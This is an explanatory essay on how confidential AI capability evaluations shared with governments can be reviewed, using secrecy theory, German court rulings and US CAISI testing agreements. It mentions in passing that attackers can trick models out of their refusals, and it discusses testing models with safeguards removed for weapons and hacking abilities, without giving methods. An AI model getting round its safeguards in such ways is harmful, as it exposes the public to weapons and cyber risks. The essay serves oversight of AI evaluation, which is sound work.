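# Reviewing Confidential AI Capability Evaluations Shared with Governments

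## What developers share with governments and what it takes to review it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, especially something dangerous such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make weapons. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release. Governments now run them too. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the US Commerce Department has its own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers give these agencies early access to models, send them test results, or do both.

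Leading companies often publish a long document with a new model, usually called a "system card" or "model card", and government agencies publish some of their findings. The rest stays with the officials who received it. A legislator who wants to know whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus may have to rely on a result that she cannot read or has no means of testing. It therefore matters which overseers can see the confidential results and what they can do with them.

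### What an evaluation consists of

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a system card on 1 September 2026 that shows all the parts of an evaluation. It covers two configurations of a new model: Claude Mythos 5.1, which has no safeguards, and Claude Fable 5.1, which has safeguards and is for general use.

Each result applies to a particular version of a model. Developers save "snapshots", or checkpoints, during training, and a later one may be more capable. After AISI published its pre-release results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, it received a newer checkpoint. This checkpoint did better on cyber tests and, for the first time, completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability.

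The tasks for Mythos 5.1 included an exercise in which Anthropic asked specialists in virology and in chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including one on designing DNA fragments that evade the screening of gene-synthesis orders and one that compared the model with 57 human participants on an RNA design problem. The expert exercise used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

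A score means little without a threshold to compare it with. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can stand in for the few specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. For a lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses it, and it applied the protections as if the model did. People therefore have to weigh the scores to reach a conclusion, and because the chemists differed so widely, competent readers could weigh them differently.

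*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns these parts into a checklist for public reports. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number and type of items, the scoring method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and how much time the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could satisfy all of it while describing a poor test.

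A government may want a version of the model without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot buy, because commercial models refuse many dangerous requests. A refusal protects the public, but it doesn't show the tester whether the model could have helped. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call a model without safeguards "pre-mitigation"; where none exists, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version for the test. They argue that this version approximates what an attacker could get by tricking the model out of its refusals, retraining it, or stealing it.

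Either result alone can mislead. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, a company may be able to offer it through a monitored service, but should not release it for download, because anyone could then remove the refusals. If a model lacks those abilities but complies with every request, it may be safe to deploy now, though its more capable successor will need better safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that government agencies and outside evaluators were mostly testing versions with the safeguards on. That has changed, at least in the United States. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Even these versions are imperfect. Anthropic noted that its helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed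 on biology tasks.

### Who produced the result

"Sharing results with a government" can mean that the developer designs and runs the test and reports the results, or that it gives the government's own staff access to the model so they can run the test themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists "pre-release testing" and "information sharing" with the US government as separate items. The two arrangements have different weaknesses.

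When a developer produces an evaluation result, it chooses what to measure and what to write down. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, call this an inherent vulnerability of documentation, since developers necessarily do most of it. Some evidence of the effects comes from American local governments that buy AI products. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed "FactSheets", forms on which vendors answer 23 open questions about their systems, and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Officials wanted the forms for risk assessment, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and the answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that an official would need. The vendors' reasons included legal risk and competitive pressure. Those worries should weigh less when only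 an agency reads the answers, which is an argument for confidential channels, although a company still has an interest in how the agency judges it.

When a government runs its own evaluation, the developer does not control the tasks or the scoring. According to NIST, CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that remained unreleased. But the developer still controls access to the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, so AISI had no pre-release result for that model to publish or keep secret. A developer can also grant access but leave little time to use it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet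 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "work with relevant government agencies" on testing its Astra model, but did not specify the length or depth of access.

### Why results stay unpublished

Commercial secrecy protects a company's business. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers fear that outside testers with deeper access can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that evaluators who serve several companies can carry know-how from one to another. Developers also fear damage to their reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. A broadly worded non-disclosure agreement may cover embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets. Material that an agreement or a law protects from disclosure is confidential, and this protection can prevent even people with a direct stake in the matter from seeing it. Cobbe,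 Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property.

Governments protect their own secrets by classifying them. Classified material carries a formal marking, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Testing whether a model can help with weapons may require a government to draw on its own knowledge of weapons, which would make the test questions sensitive regardless of the model's answers. NIST's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government may take part.

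Much material is neither confidential nor classified but simply unpublished. An agency may lack the staff to write up a test, or may not want to annoy a company whose goodwill it needs for the next one. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing this material from what is confidential or classified. When NIST announced its total of more than 40 evaluations, it did not list the models or findings, or say which evaluations were confidential, classified or simply unpublished. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems, but readers cannot learn how a particular model performed from a trend across systems.

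Who can end the secrecy depends on the reason for it. If results are commercially confidential, the company can waive its interest. If they are classified, release requires a decision by the authority that classified them. If they are merely unpublished, the agency only has to decide to publish them.

Any of the three can involve danger, since a detailed account of a weapons test may teach an attacker something. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave the hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party such as AISI, and include that party's statement in the report. The public then has to trust the third party, so someone has to be able to review that party's work too.

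### Reviewability and its five powers

Cobbe and colleagues call an automated decision process, such as one for credit or welfare, "reviewable" if the people responsible for it keep the records others need to assess it, from the system's commissioning to its effects. The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right, so it needs to know what the official considered. Records for review should be relevant to the body receiving them, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to that body. For a parliamentary committee, ten thousand pages of transcripts would be too much and a single sentence too little.

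In that usage, reviewability is a property of the process. For confidential evaluations, it makes more sense to assess it separately for each overseer, because access to the same records can vary from one body to another. Reviewability then means how far a given body can see an evaluation, check it, question those who made it, act on it and report on it to others.

These five powers are adapted from a standard account of accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A developer can be the actor and an agency the forum. When a legislature asks the agency what it did with what it knew, the agency becomes the actor. Bovens allows the obligation to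 be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so voluntary testing can qualify. But an actor free to give any account it likes is not accountable in his sense.

The relationship Bovens describes begins with information, which makes scrutiny possible. He insists that transparency alone is not enough, because there may be no one in particular scrutinising what is disclosed.

Bovens briefly mentions that a forum may question the adequacy of the information, but checking an AI model takes equipment and access as well as a right to ask. Charnock and colleagues divide the requirements into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access ranges from "black-box", where the tester can only send requests and read answers, through "grey-box", where the tester has a limited view of the internals, to "white-box", where the tester can fully inspect the internals and retrain the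 model. A tester with too little access, information or time is more likely to miss a capability that the model has.

Published reports seldom let a reader judge this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they gave each kind of context. The average was 1.25 for what the test covered, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that several of the strongest benchmark results could not be independently reproduced.

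Reviewers can fill gaps in documents by asking questions. For example, the summary of findings in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 states that all evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot, but a later page states that red teamers generally used an earlier, helpful-only one. "Section" may have meant something narrower. A reader cannot tell from the document, but someone entitled to an answer could find out with one email. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had this kind of exchange with Anthropic, and drew on the company's responses to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Asking without an entitlement to answers is less effective. A 2026 letter from the office of US congressman Greg Casar lists questions about security incidents that Anthropic had "failed to fully answer".

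Acting means attaching consequences to a judgement. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Consequences can be formal, such as fines and vetoes, or informal, such as bad publicity. For an AI model, they might be a delayed release or an order to add safeguards.

Passing on findings matters most for bodies that cannot act on them themselves. Bovens gives the examples of ombudsmen and audit offices. In many countries, these bodies expose failures and suggest remedies but leave enforcement to parliament, so an audit office would be of little use if it had to keep its findings to itself.

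An invented case shows how much these powers can differ. A company tests a new model on 200 laboratory problems that someone growing a dangerous virus would have to solve, and sets its threshold at 60 per cent. The model solves 110 problems, or 55 per cent. The company sends a legislative committee a confidential two-page summary with the score, the threshold and the conclusion that the model is safe to release. The committee can see the result. But suppose the safeguards were on, the model refused 30 of the problems, and the company counted each refusal as a failure. The model then solved nearly 65 per cent of the 170 problems it attempted. If the refused problems were no harder than the rest, the model is over the threshold.

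The committee cannot find this out because it has neither the transcripts nor the model. The company does not have to answer its letters, and the committee has no authority over the release. It also accepted the two-page summary in confidence, so it cannot share it with a regulator, or with a virologist who would have asked about refusals straight away.

### The possible reviewers

The bodies that might hold some of these powers have different purposes. A testing agency such as CAISI or AISI is closest to the evidence but may have no authority to stop a release. Security agencies can bring secret knowledge of weapons and hacking to a test, but they also have their own secrets to protect. A regulator can impose penalties where a statute provides for them. A legislature can change the statute and summon officials to explain their actions. A court can order documents to be produced in a case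 that someone has standing to bring. An outside auditor such as METR may see more than any of these bodies, but on terms the company has agreed to.

The last audience is the public, including researchers and journalists, who get what the others release. Metcalf and colleagues think a forum needs this audience. They argue that a regulator left alone with the companies it oversees gradually adopts their priorities, and that only a public able to contest its judgements, usually through the courts, corrects this. One of their examples is a man whom the Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. He knew he had been harmed and could sue. But a flawed pathogen test injures nobody until someone misuses the model, so there may be no plaintiff until it is too late. The documents the public would need to contest the result may also be the most dangerous to publish.

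## Secrecy as a relation between those who know and those kept out

Many scholars treat secrecy as a relation between people who know something and others they intend to keep from knowing it, though people often speak of a secret evaluation as if secrecy were a property of the document. On this view, a test result can at once be secret from the public, known to the company that built the model and partly known to a legislator.

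### Insiders and outsiders

*Enclosing executive secrecy* (Riese, 2021), a study of how the German parliament deals with government secrets, traces this view through sociology and philosophy. One of its sources, the philosopher Sissela Bok, holds that a secret requires intention, so an official who forgets to forward a test report is not keeping a secret. People have a reason to hide information only if someone else might want it, so every secret divides people into insiders and outsiders. Bok connected this division with power, because people who control what others know also influence what others choose to do.

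The German sociologist Georg Simmel, writing in 1906, thought that a secret's value came more from its being kept than from its content. He called it a typical error to believe that "everything secret is something essential and significant". Outsiders easily make this error because they cannot check the worth of information they do not have. A confidential evaluation might contain an alarming score or nothing that would surprise a specialist, and outsiders cannot tell which from the word "confidential" on the cover.

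Secrecy can also help people to talk. Clients tell their lawyers things they would tell nobody else, because the lawyer has promised not to repeat them. Similarly, a company that trusts a testing agency to keep its secrets may give the agency more access to the model. Sharing those secrets with more people could then reduce what the agency learns. German judges have had to decide how much weight a government may give that concern.

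Abazi (2015), in *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union*, states the relational view that secrecy is "applied to and not embodied in information". She adds that institutions also have insiders and outsiders within them, since some officials are in charge of a secret while their colleagues have no access to it. "The agency knows" may therefore mean that only a handful of testers know, and that everyone else at the agency, including the staff who answer letters from parliament, does not.

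### Masters and keepers

Not everyone who knows a secret is entitled to disclose it. Riese, following the German scholar Rösch, distinguishes the master of a secret (*Geheimnisherr*), who has the authority to disclose it, from the keeper (*Geheimnisträger*), who knows it but lacks that authority. A keeper can still leak the secret, since the distinction concerns only entitlement.

A testing agency that signs a non-disclosure agreement may lose the right to decide who sees its own findings. Suppose the agreement covers all results and lets the agency release them only with the company's consent. Even if the agency's staff designed, ran and scored the test, and understand the model's weaknesses better than anyone at the company, they cannot answer a legislator's question about the score without asking the company first. When the agency has simply chosen not to publish a result, it can release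 that result whenever it likes. A legislator who gets the same refusal in both cases cannot tell whether to press the agency or the company.

Abazi distinguishes between a direct secret, which an outsider needs one institution's consent to see, and a collective secret, which requires the consent of every institution that shares it. Collective secrets are common in the European Union, where many bodies hold each other's documents under rules against passing them on. An evaluation report could also be a collective secret if it combined a company's trade secrets with a government's classified knowledge of weapons. Even if the company agreed to publication, the report would stay closed unless the government agreed too.

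### How deep a secret is

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a US law review article, offers a way to compare secrets without knowing what is in them. Pozen starts from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between deep and shallow secrets, which he illustrates with an employee whose boss held a closed meeting about her performance. If she learns that the meeting took place but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow, and she can decide whether to try to find out more. If she has no idea that it took place, the secret is deep, and she cannot ask about it.

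The distinction between deep and shallow secrets works well for two people, but a government contains thousands, and the same secret may be deep for some of them and shallow for others. Pozen therefore replaces the distinction with a scale and uses four questions to place a secret on it: how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it.

Pozen's running example is an imaginary plot by the Central Intelligence Agency to assassinate a foreign prime minister. At first only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know. The number of people who know matters because each additional person makes a leak or a clever guess more likely. Their roles matter too, since even a few Justice Department lawyers could change what happens to the plan. Their main duty is to enforce the law, and assassinating foreign leaders is illegal, so they would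 probably object and might take the objection to other officials. Timing also matters, but Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the public heard of it right after the killing, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

A secret is deepest when a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, who therefore cannot learn about it, check it or influence its use. It is shallowest when ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what. A programme that the executive discloses to the other branches of government but not to the public falls in between.

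Published rules about secrecy make individual secrets shallower, because people can learn from them what officials may be hiding. How much people learn depends on how narrowly the secret is defined. Pozen observes that during the Second World War everyone expected the US government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have expected a nuclear one. He has no general rule for choosing between the broad description and the narrow one. The same difficulty arises in AI testing. NIST has announced how many evaluations CAISI had done, so the programme as a whole is a shallow secret at most. An evaluation of one unreleased model could still be a deep secret if nobody outside the company and the agency knew the model existed.

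The four questions do not yield a single score, and depth measures how well a secret is concealed, not whether keeping it is justified. Pozen accepts that some deep secrets may be harmless and some shallow ones objectionable. Weighing the moral arguments for and against state secrecy requires more than this scale.

### One evaluation and four audiences

The invented virus test described earlier, with its 200 laboratory problems and 60 per cent threshold, can show how these distinctions work together. This time a government agency writes the problems with the help of classified research and runs the test before release, on a version of the model without safeguards. The company has given the agency access on the condition that the results stay confidential. The model solves 116 problems, or 58 per cent, and the company decides to release it with extra monitoring of users who ask about viruses.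 It allows the agency to tell a legislative committee, in a closed briefing, that the model scored below the threshold.

| | Developer | Testing agency | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** (60 per cent) | Set it | Knows it | Knows it | Knows it from the company's website |
| **Method** (200 problems) | Knows the number and subject of the problems, but not their wording | Wrote the problems | Knows that the agency ran a biology test | Knows that the agency tests some models |
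| **Result** (58 per cent) | Knows it and may publish it | Knows it and may not pass it on | Knows only "below the threshold" | Does not know that there is a result |
| **Decision** (release with monitoring) | Made it | Heard of it a week before release | Heard of it on the day of release | Sees the release, but does not know of the monitoring |
| **Reasons** | Set them out in an internal memo | Heard a summary from the company | Knows that the memo exists | Knows nothing of the memo |

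Whether this evaluation is secret differs in almost every cell. Nobody is hiding the threshold. The problems are secret even from the developer, which built the model and usually knows more than anyone else. The result is a deep secret for the public, who have no reason to ask for it. For the legislature it is a shallow secret, but the missing detail matters a great deal. The model was four problems short of the threshold, and "below the threshold" would also have been true if it had solved only ten.

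The agency is a keeper of the score, because the company decides who else may learn it. The company has nothing to disclose about the wording of the problems, and whichever authority classified the research decides who may see that. If the committee asks for a full report with both the problems and the scores, it needs consent from the company and that authority, and each can truthfully reply that the decision is not its alone.

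The committee heard of the decision on the day of release, too late to influence it. Giving the committee the same information a week earlier would have made the secret shallower by Pozen's measure. Including one virologist in the briefing who knew to ask how close the score had come would also have made it shallower. Giving ten more legislators the same briefing would probably have made less difference.

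In the last row, the committee does not know the company's reasons, but it has a small, useful advantage over the public because it knows that a memo exists and can ask for it by name. Whether anyone has to hand over the memo depends on the law, particularly on whether the law counts a legislature among the insiders.

### Parliament as an insider in Germany

Germans have argued about this for decades. Riese compared how members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, dealt with secrecy in two fields: the intelligence agencies, and partnerships in which private companies carry out public projects. The partnerships resemble AI testing in that some of the secrets come from companies. Drawing on parliamentary debates and interviews with members, their staff and government officials, she found that parties disagreed persistently about which secrets were necessary. Agreement on democratic rules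 for keeping and overseeing secrets mattered more for the legitimacy of secrecy. Such agreement also had limits, because overseers can hardly tell whether officials have obeyed rules about things they themselves cannot see. Leiden University's account of this research (2019) reports that members accepted secrecy more readily when a threat was more concrete, as with terrorism.

One of Riese's examples is the contracts for a motorway toll. After criticism of his secret agreements with private companies, the transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, let members of parliament read the contracts in the Bundestag's secret reading room. This made the members insiders, but only in the sense that they now had to keep the secret too. Some months later, amid a scandal over what the contracts cost the state, Scheuer had his officials fetch the documents back and classify them at a higher level.

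The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 November 2017* (2017) sets out what parliament may demand from the government. In 2010, several members of parliament and the Green parliamentary group asked the government about the state railway, Deutsche Bahn, and about the supervision of banks in the years before the financial crisis. The government refused to answer some questions and answered others only in classified form. The court found that the government had violated parliament's rights on most of the points in dispute.

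The court reasoned that parliament cannot oversee a government without sharing in what the government knows. Parliament and the government share responsibility for the welfare of the state, the usual ground for secrecy, so officials may not treat parliament like the outsiders from whom the state has to protect its secrets. If both sides have effective safeguards against disclosure, the government generally cannot cite the welfare of the state as a reason to withhold information from parliament. The Bundestag has detailed rules for handling classified documents, and members who break them can face criminal penalties. The court conceded that secrets might leak anyway, but said that the same risk exists in all three branches of government. It still allowed the government to withhold classified documents if parliament will not guarantee the level of confidentiality that the government considers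 necessary.

A promise of secrecy does not by itself override parliament's right to know. That right comes from the constitution, so only interests that also have a basis in the constitution can limit it. A contract or an ordinary statute is not enough. Members had asked, for example, for the price at which the state had sold the bank IKB. The government replied that the contract of sale made the price confidential and that members had been able to inspect the documents in the secret reading room between September 2008 and October 2009. The court rejected both arguments because a confidentiality clause needed an actual reason behind it, and an earlier secret disclosure in another setting did not cancel the duty to answer a question in 2010.

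A government that refuses to answer must give reasons detailed enough for parliament to judge whether the refusal is plausible and whether to go to court, unless the need for secrecy is self-evident. The government cannot rely on stock phrases, and it cannot make up for a poor explanation by giving better reasons once a lawsuit has begun.

The same duty applies if the government answers in a classified document. The court explained that this matters because members can read the answer but may not use it in public debate. Oversight is mainly the work of the opposition, whose chief sanction is publicity, and without that debate voters cannot judge the government's conduct or parliament's response to it. Of the five powers that make up reviewability, a member with access to the reading room has the first, seeing, but has largely lost the last, reporting onward.

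One of the disputed questions concerned something similar to an AI evaluation. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, rated banks on a grid with twelve fields, and members of parliament asked how it had rated particular banks between 2005 and 2008, evidently to find out whether the grid had picked up the risks that led to the crisis. The court thought this a weighty reason for asking. But it also recognized that if the public saw the ratings without the details behind them, the market might react badly to any rating below the top one. It could not readily dismiss the government's fear that even old ratings might set off a new crisis. On this question, the government had been right to classify the answer, so that parliament could see the ratings without the public seeing them.

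A score on a dangerous-capability test resembles a bank's rating. An official body produces it, it concerns a private company's product, and a bare number can mislead readers who do not know how the body arrived at it. The analogy fails if the details themselves are dangerous, as with the wording of a weapons question, because readers cannot learn how to cause a bank run from a bank's rating.

### The American search terms

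The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), made by the same judges a year before the judgment on banks and railways, allowed the government to withhold evidence from a parliamentary committee of inquiry because a foreign partner objected. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched data from an internet hub using terms, known as selectors, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. After press reports in 2013 that the joint work had affected Germans and European Union offices, the Bundestag set up the committee, which asked for the lists of selectors. The government asked the United States for permission to hand them over, did not get it, and refused the committee's request. Two opposition groups, the Left and the Greens, then sued.

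The refusal rested on originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a secret decides who else may see it. Intelligence services call it the third-party rule. A service that receives information may not pass it to a third party, or use it for another purpose, unless the supplier consents. The supplier remains, in the court's words, "master of such information" after sharing it. The receiving state must make reasonable efforts to obtain consent, but it may not go ahead without it.

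The outcome then depended on whether a parliament overseeing its own intelligence service counts as a third party. The court concluded that it does, because under the rule the supplier decides whom it regards as a third party, and the United States had expressly taken that view. The committee was therefore an outsider to the NSA, even though German constitutional law treats it as an insider. The court rejected the argument that both countries subject their services to parliamentary oversight, so each could expect the other's overseers to take an interest.

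The court agreed that parliament's right to evidence covered the lists in principle. The government's commitment to the United States could not by itself limit that right, since such commitments rank below the constitution. The court still ruled against the committee, because breaking the commitment was likely to damage Germany's security. The German and American services depended on each other, and the United States had already taken steps in response to the affair and announced further consequences if the lists were handed over. The judges reviewed this forecast only lightly, reasoning that Germany cannot control how foreign relations develop and that its government therefore needs wide discretion in judging them.

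Critics replied that parliamentary oversight is as much a part of intelligence work as cooperation with foreign services, and that a government that cannot reconcile the two should renegotiate the terms or end the cooperation. The court answered that Germany could then lose essential knowledge for years and might fail to detect terrorist plots. This is a serious reason, but the more a state needs a partner's information, the more say the partner has over which of the state's own overseers may see it. The court itself noted that international cooperation partly separates intelligence work from democratic responsibility, and saw this as a reason why oversight was especially necessary.

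The judges also relied on what the committee had received instead of the lists. The government had shown it the agreements with the United States and told it how the BND filtered the selectors and how many it had rejected. An expert whom both sides trusted had studied the lists, guided by the committee's questions, and had reported on the kinds of targets, which included German embassies and European Union institutions. The court said that this did not satisfy the committee's right to the lists, but that it did leave parliament partly informed. In the court's view, the names of the people and bodies affected were "more a matter of general and political interest" than something the committee needed for its work. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, since a committee investigating who had spied on whom might reasonably consider the names central to its work.

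In Pozen's terms, the lists were a fairly shallow secret by 2016. The committee knew that they existed, roughly what was in them and who was withholding them. It still could not get them, because knowing a great deal about a secret does not give outsiders power over whoever keeps it.

### A company's secret and a foreign partner's

An AI developer resembles the NSA in that it supplies something the government wants and cannot easily produce itself, attaches conditions, and can stop supplying it. Riese groups foreign states and private companies together as third parties whose interests a government may cite to justify its own secrecy, and notes that scholars dispute how far either can bind the state. A testing agency could say, almost in the German government's words, that the results are not its to release and that it would lose access to the next model if it released them anyway.

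The Federal Constitutional Court was much stricter about a version of this argument in the banking case than in the selectors case. A regulator cannot assume that companies will cooperate less if parliament learns what they have told it. It needs specific evidence, because otherwise the argument would cover everything companies submit and remove the whole field from oversight. The court pointed out that American and British financial regulators reported extensively to their legislatures and still functioned. The court also said that if BaFin did depend on what banks chose to tell it, the legislature should give it stronger powers.

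The main difference between the two kinds of supplier is that a parliament can pass a law obliging a company to hand over information, but no German law can oblige the NSA to do so. If a government chooses voluntary testing and then argues that companies might leave, the legislature could fix that weakness by law. Under the German test, the government would also have to show that disclosure to parliament in particular would drive a company away. Showing that companies sometimes withhold models, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, would not be enough.

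A company has the better claim in one respect. The German constitution protects the trade secrets of private businesses as part of the freedom to pursue an occupation, so the government has to weigh them even if disclosure would not harm the state. (Deutsche Bahn could not rely on this protection, because the state owned all of it.) But the court interpreted trade secrets narrowly. Members had asked how often BaFin's staff attended the board meetings of particular banks, and the court held that what an authority does is not a company's trade secret merely because the company would like it hidden. By that reasoning, a developer could hardly claim as its own secret how many tests an agency ran on its model or how many days the agency had to run them, though it would have a stronger claim over the model's architecture.

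The German rulings bind only German institutions, and other legislatures, such as the US Congress, have different rights and means of access. The two suppliers also differ less when the developer is foreign. Most governments that want to test leading American models cannot compel the company at its headquarters. They can set conditions for selling a model in their own country, but the company may then sell it elsewhere instead, which leaves the government closer to the BND's position than to BaFin's.

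Originator control can also apply to material the government brings to a test. If an agency bases its weapons questions on intelligence from an allied service, the third-party rule covers that material. A parliamentary committee would then need the foreign government's consent to read the questions, even if the developer waived all its rights.

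## Voluntary testing agreements with the US Commerce Department

Many leading AI developers are American, so the US government could compel them to cooperate in ways that most other governments cannot. It partly did so for a little over a year, but since January 2025, CAISI's access to new models has depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

### From a legal duty to voluntary agreements

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than had been used to train any known model at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. These companies had to tell the federal government about their training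 plans, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of their "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

The duty covered only results that the companies produced. Companies did not have to hand over their models, so officials could not repeat the tests. The public would not have learned much either, because the Defense Production Act lets companies request confidential treatment for what they submit. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty.

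In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute would suggest safety improvements. When Biden's order was revoked, the government lost its right to the companies' own results, but the agreements remained in effect, so it kept access to models for as long as the companies were willing to grant it.

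Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. His department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The department wanted CAISI to promote American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST wrote that they built on "previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took the phrase to mean earlier deals with the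 three newly announced companies. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's main trade group, welcomed the news and praised the voluntary approach.

### How the testing works

A developer gives CAISI a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI's staff test it. They concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. That phrase comes from the unit's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the unit's newest name.

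Evaluators from other parts of the government can also take part. CAISI convenes them in the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which was formed in November 2024. Its first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Their expertise matters because a weapons chemist at a national laboratory can probably tell whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, which a computer scientist may be unable to do.

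Some of this work may take place in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing, which leaves open how often it happens. NIST describes CAISI's role as leading "unclassified evaluations" and coordinating with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. This suggests that other agencies lead most of the classified work, and CAISI could not publish their results on its own authority.

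After a test, the evaluators give the developer feedback, and the developer decides what to do with it. NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements". For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

Outsiders rarely see such an exchange. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. The cards don't show whether CAISI found nothing or reported its findings privately.

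### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

By early June 2026, NIST's website carried at least five reports on particular models, while CAISI had announced a total of more than 40 evaluations in May. Two of the reports covered joint tests with Britain from late 2024, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The others covered Chinese models: *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

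Five reports out of 40 evaluations is one in eight, but the true share may be lower. NIST gave its total of more than 40 "such evaluations" directly after a sentence about testing under the agreements with developers, so the total may leave out Chinese models, which CAISI could download without anyone's agreement. In that case, only the two reports from 2024 count toward it. Those two are also the only full reports on American models among the five, and developers have since replaced both models several times.

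The published reports are detailed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) summarises a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI finished the work on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, and published it nine days later. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In hacking, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

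CAISI puts models on a common scale by combining their results on many tasks. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 per cent. The charts show the uncertainty of each estimate, and appendices explain the method.

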